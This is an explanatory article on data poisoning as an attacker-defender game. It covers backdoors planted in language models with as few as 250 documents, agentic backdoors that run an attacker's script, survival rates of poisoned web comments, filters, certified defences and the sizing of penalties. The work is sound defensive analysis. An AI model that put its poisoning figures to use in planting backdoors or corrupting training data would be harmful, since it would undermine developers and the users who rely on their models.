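# Data poisoning as a game in which the defender detects and penalises the attacker

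## What poisoning attacks are and how game theory describes them

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those examples, or of the training updates derived from them, to change what the system learns. A spammer can poison a spam filter by planting misleading messages in the mail it learns from, and a propagandist can try to poison a chatbot by posting articles in the hope that its developer will collect them as training data. Security researchers described the problem long before today's language models. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) distinguished "causative" attacks that interfere with training, such as poisoning, from "exploratory" attacks that probe the finished system for mistakes.

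The defender, the party that trains the model, can respond by filtering out suspicious data, paying for audits (checks of selected data or contributors), banning a contributor or withholding payment. An attacker who knows this will plan around these measures, and the defender can anticipate that planning. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, describes this contest precisely.

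### Where training data comes from

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection that developers gather mostly from the public web. Almost anyone can write something that might end up there. How much of it gets through is a separate matter, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated it for one route, the comment sections under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the insertion of poisoned comments. Of these, 71.9% survived the step that turns a page into plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that poison aimed at a random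 page reaches the training data is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final collection has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a script that posts comments automatically. Graf and colleagues did not attack any live sites and tested the filters of only one open pipeline, so the figure for a commercial developer could be quite different.

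People do try to poison AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to flood the web with misleading text, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that AI systems learn badly from them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, has tried to make chatbots repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found popular chatbots citing pages associated with the network. These citations do not prove that the network got into anyone's training data, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found by searching.

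After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on much smaller sets of chosen examples. Many of these come from paid annotators, who write example answers or judge which of two answers is better. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an attacker who corrupts 1–5% of such judgements can shift what a model says. Training data can also come from users. A spam filter that keeps retraining on what its users mark as junk learns from anyone with an account, and Barreno and colleagues warned that a gradual attack on such a system may be hard to notice.

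In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals or phones, compute updates on their own data, and a server combines the updates without seeing the data. A dishonest participant can corrupt its data or send a false update, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls "model poisoning" in its 2023 taxonomy of attacks. Honest participants can also hold poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a result by Zhao and colleagues in which less than 10% of the data was poisoned and all of the poison was held by honest participants. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences that look for malicious participants did not detect it.

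How far a developer can penalise an attacker depends on which of these routes the attacker uses. The developer can discard an anonymous web comment but can do little to its author. An annotator or federated participant usually has an account and often expects payment, and so has something to lose.

### What attackers try to achieve

Some attacks are meant to make a model worse at everything. Barreno and colleagues call these availability attacks, because a system that makes enough errors becomes unusable. Their example is an intrusion detector that rejects so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off. One simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker marks junk mail as good and good mail as junk.

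A targeted attack changes the output on particular inputs without affecting the rest. The attacker may want a detector to miss one known exploit, or a chatbot to favour one company. Graf and colleagues planted company preferences of this kind, such as Citroen over Renault.

A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model behave normally until a trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in its input. The model then does what the attacker chose. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing wrong.

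### How much poison an attack needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker must write more documents to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones trained on far more text. The other 36 were models of the two smallest sizes,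 trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter, which let the team check whether the amount of clean text mattered at a fixed model size.

Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the models' training text. Each document contained up to a thousand characters of ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and nowhere else. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the team trained a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little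 difference.

Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies a good deal. *TARE* (2026) found that attack success levelled off at 250 documents in a different set-up with a 410-million-parameter model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tunings of an agent, a model that issues commands to other software, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, and it never did with fewer than 750. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by contrast, 23 poisoned examples gave a reliable backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer were enough in a 7-billion-parameter model. So the figure of 250 applies to one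 simple behaviour under one kind of training, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The most direct test of harmful behaviour so far had mixed results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then turned the models into agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued this command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1% of prompts with the file path, so the backdoor grew stronger with model size. But when the poison was cut to 2,500 documents, ten times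 the well-known figure of 250, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run.

Graf and colleagues found, in contrast, that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from a larger model. Poison at 0.1% of tokens moved their 1.3-billion-parameter model 19 percentage points towards the favoured company, and 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. A 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points. The results may differ because the earlier experiment planted a backdoor, while Graf and colleagues planted a preference that appears without a trigger. Clean fine-tuning data never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the model doesn't unlearn its response to it, but it can unlearn an open preference.

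Some theory helps explain why so little poison can suffice. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a very small model exactly to find how strong a trigger (α) the attacker needs when a fraction π of one class of the data is poisoned. If the model cannot adapt its internal features, α scales as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poison a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, α scales as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. The required strength still depends on the fraction, so the result explains the direction of the experimental finding but does not derive a constant number of poisoned examples.

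In availability attacks, the damage does depend on the poisoned share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε rose. The deterioration followed a power law, roughly C·ε^a, with C and a depending on model size and training time. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would have almost no effect by this measure. Activists who hope to make chatbots useless therefore need more poisoned documents as the training set grows, while attackers planting a backdoor largely do not.

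A defender also cannot rely on diluting the poison with clean data. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data of the same kind as the poison strengthened a planted trait, though adding general instruction data did not.

### Players, moves and payoffs

A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and numerical payoffs that measure how much each player values each outcome. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) reviews many games between a learner and an adversary, most of them about spam. A smaller game with invented numbers is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

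A company trains a model on data the public submits. It can run a loose filter, which removes almost nothing, or a strict one, which removes everything unusual, including unusual data from honest people. A poisoner can send bold poison, which does great harm but differs greatly from the honest data, or subtle poison, which does less harm but resembles the honest data. The entries show how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses.

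| | Bold poison | Subtle poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose filter** | 8 | 3 |
| **Strict filter** | 2 | 5 |

The strict filter stops bold poison, but the defender loses 2 points because it also removes honest data. If the attacker uses subtle poison, the filter misses it and the defender loses another 3 points, for a total of 5.

Suppose the poisoner wants the model to be as inaccurate as possible. Every point the company loses is then a point the poisoner gains, so the game is zero-sum. A player's best response is the move with the highest payoff for that player, given the other player's move. The poisoner's best response is bold poison against the loose filter (a gain of 8 rather than 3) and subtle poison against the strict filter (5 rather than 2). The company's best response is the strict filter against bold poison and the loose filter against subtle poison.

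A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If U_c and U_p are the payoffs of the company and the poisoner, strategies f and p form an equilibrium when U_c(f, p) ≥ U_c(f′, p) for every other f′, and U_p(f, p) ≥ U_p(f, p′) for every other p′. No cell of the table meets both conditions. In each cell, one player would gain by switching strategy, and these switches form a cycle.

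The game has an equilibrium once the players can use mixed strategies, meaning they choose at random with fixed probabilities. If the company applies the strict filter with probability q, the model loses 8 − 6q points on average to bold poison and 3 + 2q to subtle poison. At q = 5/8, both losses are 4.25 points, so the poisoner gains nothing by preferring either. The poisoner sends bold poison a quarter of the time, which likewise leaves the company with nothing to gain by changing q.

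So far neither side has seen the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and responds. A company that has to announce one fixed filter should choose the strict one and lose 5 points to subtle poison. If it can instead pick a filter at random, announcing the probabilities but keeping each draw secret, it loses only 4.25 on average. Kim and colleagues want to audit annotators on this principle, and point out that Los Angeles airport has used such games to plan its security patrols. It is debatable which side leads. Dasgupta and Collins treat the learner as the usual leader because it publishes its classifier. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data. In the example, if the poisoner had to commit to one kind of poison first,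 it would send the subtle kind, and the company would respond with the loose filter and lose 3 points.

The zero-sum assumption suits an availability attack but fits a backdoor badly, because the backdoor's owner wants the model to stay accurate so that people keep using it. Dasgupta and Collins report the objection that zero-sum models are too pessimistic, since the learner's loss may not equal the adversary's gain. Penalties can also make the game non-zero-sum, because a banned annotator loses future wages that may not go to anyone else.

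### Detection and false accusation

The filter in the example caught either all the poison of a given kind or none of it. Real filters and audits catch only some of the poison and also flag some honest data, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The defender flags the data | The defender accepts the data |
|---|---|---|
| **The data is poisoned** | Detection: the poison stays out, and the attacker may face a penalty | Missed attack (false negative): the poison enters training |
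| **The data is honest** | False accusation (false positive): the defender loses good data, and an honest contributor may suffer | Correct acceptance |

The bottom row matters because poison is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 contributions are poisoned, and a filter flags 90% of the poisoned contributions and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9 poisoned contributions and about 100 honest ones, so only about one accusation in twelve is correct. That may be tolerable if the defender merely drops the flagged data, but it is much harder to justify if accused contributors lose their pay.

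If the defender penalises attackers, the detection probability must be the chance that the defender both notices the poison and identifies who sent it. Attribution can make a weak check much stronger. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned examples and each check catches a poisoned example only 1% of the time, independently of the others. The checks remove two or three examples on average, so they are nearly useless as a filter. But if all 250 come from one account, the chance that at least one exposes the sender is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of examples. If each example from an honest contributor has a one in a thousand chance of triggering a false accusation, a contributor who sends 250 has a 22% chance of being falsely accused at least once.

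## Deciding whether the model needs the defender's response

Most researchers who study poisoning compute the attacker's best move against a learner that trains as usual, rather than building a game in which both sides choose. This simpler model is enough for some purposes. Whether a developer needs the game depends on what the simpler model leaves out and on whether the defender could do anything in practice that the attacker would notice.

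### The standard attack model

The usual model is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation: one optimisation problem with another inside it. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, give a recent version for logistic regression, a simple classifier that assigns each input a probability of belonging to one of two classes. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with fixed labels to the training set, and chooses their features. Let D be the clean data, P the poisoned points, w the model's weights, and L the loss, which measures how badly the model fits a set of data. The attacker's problem is then:

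maximise L(D, ŵ) over P,

where ŵ is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w) + λ‖w‖²

The first line describes the attack, and the second describes training, with a last term that discourages large weights. The learner trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, but the attacker counts only the harm on clean data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the first line becomes a minimisation for a targeted attack, because the attacker wants a low loss on the outputs it has chosen.

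The learner in this model reacts to the poison only by fitting whatever data arrives, so ŵ changes with P. Moreira Costa and colleagues write that the defender trains "unknowingly" on contaminated data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the same assumption, that the defender discards no points because it has no prior knowledge of the attack. The model contains no filter, audit or penalty. Adding poison also doesn't in itself reduce the attacker's payoff, so the attacker has no reason to use less of it.

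A small invented example shows how much this can matter. A learner estimates an average from 1,000 honest measurements, which all lie between −3 and 3 and average 0. The system accepts any value from −100 to 100, and an attacker can add 30 points. The two-level solution puts all 30 at 100, which moves the average to 30 × 100 / 1,030 ≈ 2.9. If the learner discards values outside −3 to 3 before averaging, this attack has no effect. But an attacker who knows about the filter puts the points at 3 instead, which moves the average to 30 × 3 / 1,030 ≈ 0.09. A model that leaves out the filter therefore overstates the damage more than thirtyfold. A defender who tests the filter only against the original attack will wrongly conclude that it stops every attack.

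### Why researchers leave the defence out

Even without a defence, the two-level problem is hard to solve. To improve a poisoned point x, the attacker needs to know how the loss on clean data changes as x moves. But x affects that loss only through the trained weights:

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂ŵ) · (∂ŵ/∂x)

The last factor is the change in the trained weights when one training point moves. Finding it takes either repeated retraining or slow calculations with second derivatives. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, timed attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, with poison equal to 3% of the training set. An earlier method that builds poisoned points one at a time took 2,153 hours against a small convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Their own method, which trains a second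 network to generate all the points together, took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points.

Logistic regression is easier because training has exactly one best solution, so the attacker can replace the inner problem with an equation for that solution. Moreira Costa and colleagues found attacks in under a second on average on seven of eight datasets. Poison equal to 5% of the training set cut accuracy by 26 points on email data but only 1.4 points on breast cancer data. Even with an hour of computing per case, they had difficulty proving that no better attack existed. If the defender also chose its filter optimally, the problem would gain a third level.

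This difficulty is a fair reason to leave the response out of a study that only aims to show that an attack exists, but a weaker one when a developer has to choose a defence, because a game with a few coarse options is easy to solve. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) built such a game for vehicles that jointly train a detector of false safety messages. The attacker takes over some vehicles and alters harmless messages in their training data to resemble malicious ones, so that the detector learns to let malicious messages through. The defender can relabel or remove suspicious examples. Sagduyu and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeds with the defence (r_D) and without it (r_A). In their game, the attacker chooses whether to attack at a cost c_A, and the defender chooses whether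 to defend at a cost c_D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.5 and c_D = 0.15. Attacking pays if nobody defends (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3) and loses if somebody does (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3). Defending is worth its cost only if an attack is likely enough. In equilibrium both sides randomise:

- The attacker attacks with probability c_D / (r_A − r_D) = 1/4.
- The defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D) = 1/2.

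An attack then both occurs and succeeds 12.5% of the time. In a model with no defender, the attacker attacks every time and succeeds 80% of the time. Sagduyu and colleagues varied the two costs freely and did not measure them, so their work shows how deterrence could arise in such a network but gives no evidence that real attackers face costs high enough to deter them.

Other researchers leave the response out because they want a worst case. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, designed attacks on adversarial training, a method that makes models robust by training them on deliberately perturbed inputs. They concede that the learner could adapt to their attacks, call this "an endless game between an attacker and a learner", and instead study the worst corruption of a fixed learner's data. This avoids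 having to guess what the attacker wants, earns or fears, and a defender that can tolerate the worst case needs no further analysis. But a worst-case analysis takes the amount of poison as given, and a ban or a fine works by changing that amount. A developer therefore cannot use the analysis to decide whether to spend money on a better filter or on checking who its contributors are.

Experiments also tend to last one round. Lu and colleagues train a clean model, compute the poison, retrain from scratch on the mixture and measure the loss of accuracy. A ban cannot matter in such an experiment because there is no later round from which to exclude the attacker. A single round is realistic for a model trained once on a frozen dataset whose contributors never return, but not for a spam filter that retrains every day or for federated learning, in which the same participants send updates repeatedly.

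A defender can respond after training, even within a single round. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) points out that a developer who detects a backdoor may examine the model more closely, retrain it or throw it away. Planting more poisoned images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum built a detector and a repair method that use a small set of trusted images. With trusted sets of 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, two standard image collections, they countered all the attacks they tested and lost at most 2% accuracy. The six attacks they surveyed were older than these defences, so an attacker who prepared for the defences might do better. Still, a study that measures only whether the backdoor works will overstate the threat from an attacker who also has to stay hidden.

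The last common reason for leaving out penalties is that web data is anonymous. The developer can discard a poisoned comment but can't punish its author, so the attacker loses only the effort of posting. Leaving out penalties is sound for data of this kind, because a more elaborate game would not make them enforceable.

Leaving out the filter as well is unsound, because a defender can filter data without knowing who poisoned it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) observes that a defender who detects added poison can avoid training on it, so many formulations of the attack now require the poison to pass a known detector. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that a defender may discard the entire training set after detecting an attack, which thwarts the attacker completely even if the defender never identifies them.

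### What a fixed filter can guarantee

A filter was the first defensive response that researchers analysed against every possible attack at once. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a game with three steps:

1. Nature draws n clean training points.
2. The attacker, who knows these points and the defender's algorithm, adds εn poisoned ones.
3. The defender discards every point outside a feasible set F, trains on the rest and suffers the resulting error on new data.

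Their filter combines two rules. One removes points too far from the centre of their class, which leaves a sphere of permitted points. The other removes points based only on how far they lie along the line joining the two class centres, which leaves a slab.

The aim is a certificate, an upper limit on the damage from any attack of the given size. Steinhardt and colleagues first replace the error on new data with the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable for a large dataset. They then add the loss on the poison, which can only raise the total, and assume that the filter removes no important honest points. For a given model θ, the worst poison is now a single permitted point repeated εn times, so the total loss per clean point is at most

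U(θ) = L(D, θ)/n + ε · (largest loss on any single point in F)

Every θ gives a valid upper limit, and the lowest is the most useful. The algorithm finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the attack, adjusts the model, and repeats. It ends with an upper limit and a concrete attack, whose damage gives a lower limit. When the two limits nearly meet, the defender knows that no other attack can do much more damage. The limits are certain to meet only if the loss is convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and F does not depend on the poison.

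Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier. Their filter first used the true class centres, which no real defender knows, and then estimated the centres from the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Poison added | Error if the filter knows the true centres | Error if the filter estimates the centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 1% | 30% | At most 4% in tests; certified limit 7% | 40% |
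| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1% | 30% | At most 4% in tests; certified limit 10% | 22% |
| IMDB (written reviews) | 12% | 3% | 23% | – |

The same filter protects the images well but the reviews badly. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, and the centres of the two classes lie close together. This gives the attacker a wide choice of poisoned points that the filter will accept.

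The last column shows what happens when the attacker can move the filter. In the averaging example, suppose the attacker adds 300 points and the learner discards everything more than 3 from the average of all the data. Points placed at 3.9 pull that average up to 0.9, so they are exactly 3 away and the filter accepts them. If the filter were centred on the true average, the attacker could place points no further than 3 and would move the average by only 0.7. The attack on MNIST-1-7 exploits the same weakness by rotating the slab until it admits points that the original filter would reject. With 5% poison or less, the images remained safe even from this attack.

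A developer can use these certificates to compare defences before deployment, but not to certify a deployed model, because calculating them requires the clean data. They also do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The defender also decides very little in this game. It fixes the filter in advance, and the attacker knows the filter and always adds the full εn points. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that an attacker who knows a fixed filter will obviously put the poison just inside its boundary, and they propose choosing the filter's strength at random. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later designed attacks that took the filters into account, and these did better than earlier attacks against the same kind of defence.

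Later certificates cover more kinds of training and attack. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the damage from an attacker who knows everything about the training process, including the model's starting weights. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for ordinary training without a special defence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies defences that train on random subsets of the data and add random noise. Its method can combine limits on the number of examples the attacker corrupts, the size of the change to each one, and the size of the change to the finished model's inputs. But the analyst still has to supply those limits. A certificate for 3% poison is useful only if something keeps the attacker to 3%, and the certificate doesn't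 identify what would do that.

### What changes when the learner anticipates the attack

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, usually with the attacker as leader. They also tested what happens when the order of play changes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each digit classifier lost with 3% poisoned data.

| Classifier | Attacker moves first | Learner moves first |
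|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Three-layer neural network | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 |

The attack did less damage in every case when the learner moved first, and the convolutional network lost less than half as much. But in both orders the learner can only set its weights, with no filter and no power to penalise anyone. The experiment therefore shows that anticipation alone has some value, but not how much more a defender could gain by committing to an audit or a fine.

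The same experiments also show a problem with treating the game as zero-sum. When Lu and colleagues made the attacker maximise the same loss that the learner minimises, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points, and both neural networks became slightly more accurate. Points that are hard to fit raise the training loss without necessarily harming the model on new data. The certificates above rely on the zero-sum assumption, which keeps their upper limits valid for simple classifiers. But a developer who used it to find the most dangerous attack on a neural network would find a harmless one.

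*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) comes closer to a full game. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards it receives. The attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making a policy of its choice beat every other by a margin ε_A. The defender sees only the altered rewards, but because the attacker makes the smallest change that works, the defender can work out which original rewards could have led to them. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of those cases.

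To do this, the defender has to guess an upper limit ε_D on the attacker's margin ε_A. The defence works as intended if ε_D is at least as large as ε_A, but if it is smaller, the defender ends up with exactly the policy the attacker wanted. If the guess is very high and nobody has attacked, the defender may give up the policy that is actually best. A strategic attacker would therefore try to set its margin just above the defender's guess, although a larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards, which it wants to keep small. Banihashem and colleagues recognised that each side's choice depends on the other's, and left that game to future work.

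More recent work models some of the defender's behaviour. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), which studies algorithms that find closely connected groups in a network, the attacker moves first and the defender responds by strengthening its detection algorithm. Sagduyu and colleagues let both sides decide whether to act at all. Other recent studies keep the older model. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker poisons the records from which an agent learns how its environment behaves, and the agent finds the best policy for the false environment. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) reuses the set-up of Lu and colleagues to test a new way of solving two-level problems.

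### A test for practitioners

A developer should first estimate how much damage the largest plausible amount of poison would do to the trained model with the existing filter in place. If that damage is tolerable, the developer can leave the defender's response out of the model of the attack. Otherwise, the answers to four questions determine how much of the response to include.

| Question | If the answer is no |
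|---|---|
| Can the defender observe the attack, in the data, the updates or the trained model? | Use the two-level model, and plan for the worst case. |
| Can the defender identify who sent the poison? | Include filters and the option of discarding the data, but leave out bans and fines. |
| Can the defender exclude the sender or charge them money? | Treat identification as a better filter, which can remove everything from that source. |
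| Does the attacker care about being excluded or charged? | Include the response for the poison it removes, and do not count on deterrence. |

If all four answers are yes, advice based on a model without penalties is likely to be wrong, because the attacker's decision whether to attack depends on the penalties.

For an activist who posts misleading comments across the web, the answer to the second question is usually no, because the developer may be able to block a website but the activist can move to another. For a paid annotator, all four answers can be yes, since the developer knows the account and controls the wages. The last answer changes to no if the annotator can open a new account for almost nothing, or if an outsider pays the annotator far more than the job does.

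Shared training needs more care because the participant who sends the poison may not be the attacker. If a hijacked vehicle is excluded, the penalty falls on its owner, while the attacker loses access to one vehicle and can look for another. In the federated attack described earlier, honest participants held all the poisoned data, so a fine would have punished only people who had done nothing wrong.

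## Setting the payoffs: gain, detection, penalty and false accusation

A developer who can detect poisoned data, identify its sender and impose a penalty still has to choose how large the penalty should be. It must be large enough to deter attacks but small enough that honest people will still work for the developer, since every check sometimes leads to a false accusation. The developer can calculate both limits from a few estimates and see whether any penalty lies between them.

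### The smallest penalty that deters

Let G be the attacker's gain if the attack goes undetected, c the cost of mounting it, p the detection probability and F the penalty. Suppose that detection also destroys the gain, because the developer removes the poison before training, and that the attacker is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average payoff matters. The attacker gains G with probability 1 − p, loses F with probability p, and spends c either way. Attacking fails to pay when

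(1 − p)G − pF − c ≤ 0, or F ≥ ((1 − p)G − c)/p

If G = 20 and c = 1, in any unit of money, a penalty of 18 is enough to deter attackers when the developer catches half of them. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty must be at least 360.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which concerns audits of private datasets, gives the same condition without the attack cost. The sanction must be 9 times the gain if the detection probability is 10%, and 19 times if it is 5%. These figures assume one attempt. A cheat who can secretly repeat the audit until it comes out clean is caught only if every attempt detects the cheating. With five attempts, a detection probability of 10% falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and the sanction must be 99,999 times the gain. A poisoner who can test samples on the developer's filter through throwaway accounts, and submit only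 those that pass, has much the same advantage.

### The largest penalty that honest participants accept

An honest participant earns R for work that costs C in time and effort. With probability q the defender falsely accuses this participant, who then loses the pay and suffers the penalty too. Taking part is worthwhile only when

(1 − q)R − qF − C ≥ 0, or F ≤ ((1 − q)R − C)/q

With R = 10, C = 2 and q = 0.05, the ceiling is 150. The table compares it with the smallest penalty that deters the attacker.

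| Detection probability | Smallest penalty that deters | Is it below the ceiling of 150? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 18 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 75 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 170 | No |
| 0.05 | 360 | No |

At a detection probability of 0.5, any penalty from 18 to 150 stops attackers without driving away honest participants. Below a detection probability of about 0.11, any penalty large enough to stop attackers also drives away honest participants.

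Both probabilities apply to the whole job. In the earlier case of an account that sends 250 examples, p was 92% and q was 22%, so with the same payoffs the penalty would have to lie between about 0.7 and 26. Checking every example means a smaller penalty is enough to deter the attacker, but it also greatly lowers the upper limit on the penalty.

### Better detection or higher fines

The idea that a heavy penalty can make up for rare detection comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, treats offenders as people who compare the expected value of a crime with that of their other options. A risk-neutral offender in this model responds only to the product of the probability of conviction and the fine. Catching offenders requires police and courts, whereas a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders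 and impose enormous fines on them.

Becker saw that this might fail in practice, since juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. They also show that mistaken convictions can justify much lower fines if people dislike risk, because those who obey the law usually far outnumber those who break it.

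For a developer, the ceiling on F limits Becker's substitution. When p and q are both small, some penalty works roughly if

p/q ≥ (G − c)/(R − C)

In the example, the right-hand side is 19/8, so the check must accuse an attacker at least about 2.4 times as often as an honest participant. When p and q are both 0.05, it accuses the two equally often, and an accusation is no evidence of guilt. Rare detection can still deter attackers if false accusations are rarer. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.02, the ceiling rises to 390, which allows a penalty of 360.

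A developer also gains little by lowering the same check's threshold. Suppose this raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 and q from 0.05 to 0.1. The smallest deterrent penalty falls from 170 to 75, but the ceiling falls from 150 to 70. The developer needs better evidence, such as a second check that confirms the first, or records that link each example to its sender.

Higher pay can also help. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the economist Ivan Png, who showed that a subsidy can bring back honest people driven away by the risk of a mistaken fine. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, raising pay from 10 to 12 is just enough to make a penalty of 188 work, even if the attacker's gain also rises by 2. But the developer has to pay everyone the extra 2.

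Detection has a further advantage when it destroys the attacker's gain. At p = 0.5 and F = 18, the attacker breaks even. Raising the fine by 10% lowers the expected payoff by 0.9, whereas raising the detection probability by 10% lowers it by 1.9, because the attacker also loses the gain more often. Becker inferred from crime statistics that offenders like risk, since they responded more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that this does not follow if a convicted offender loses the gain. The attacker in this example is risk-neutral and still responds more to detection than to the fine.

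### When the attacker keeps the gain

Becker's offender keeps the proceeds of the crime and pays the fine out of them. The condition for deterrence is then G − pF − c ≤ 0, or

F ≥ (G − c)/p

This minimum is always G higher than before, because the penalty must also cancel the gain. In the example, it rises from 18 to 38 at p = 0.5 and from 360 to 380 at p = 0.05, so the difference matters most when detection is good.

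Whether a detected attacker keeps the gain depends on when detection happens. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, assume that the attacker does keep it, as when the owner of a malicious phone app makes money before a store removes the app. They say the assumption does not fit spam, because nobody reads a message that the filter has stopped. An attacker who plants a backdoor gains nothing if the developer finds the poison before training, but may already have profited if somebody finds it after the model has been in use for months.

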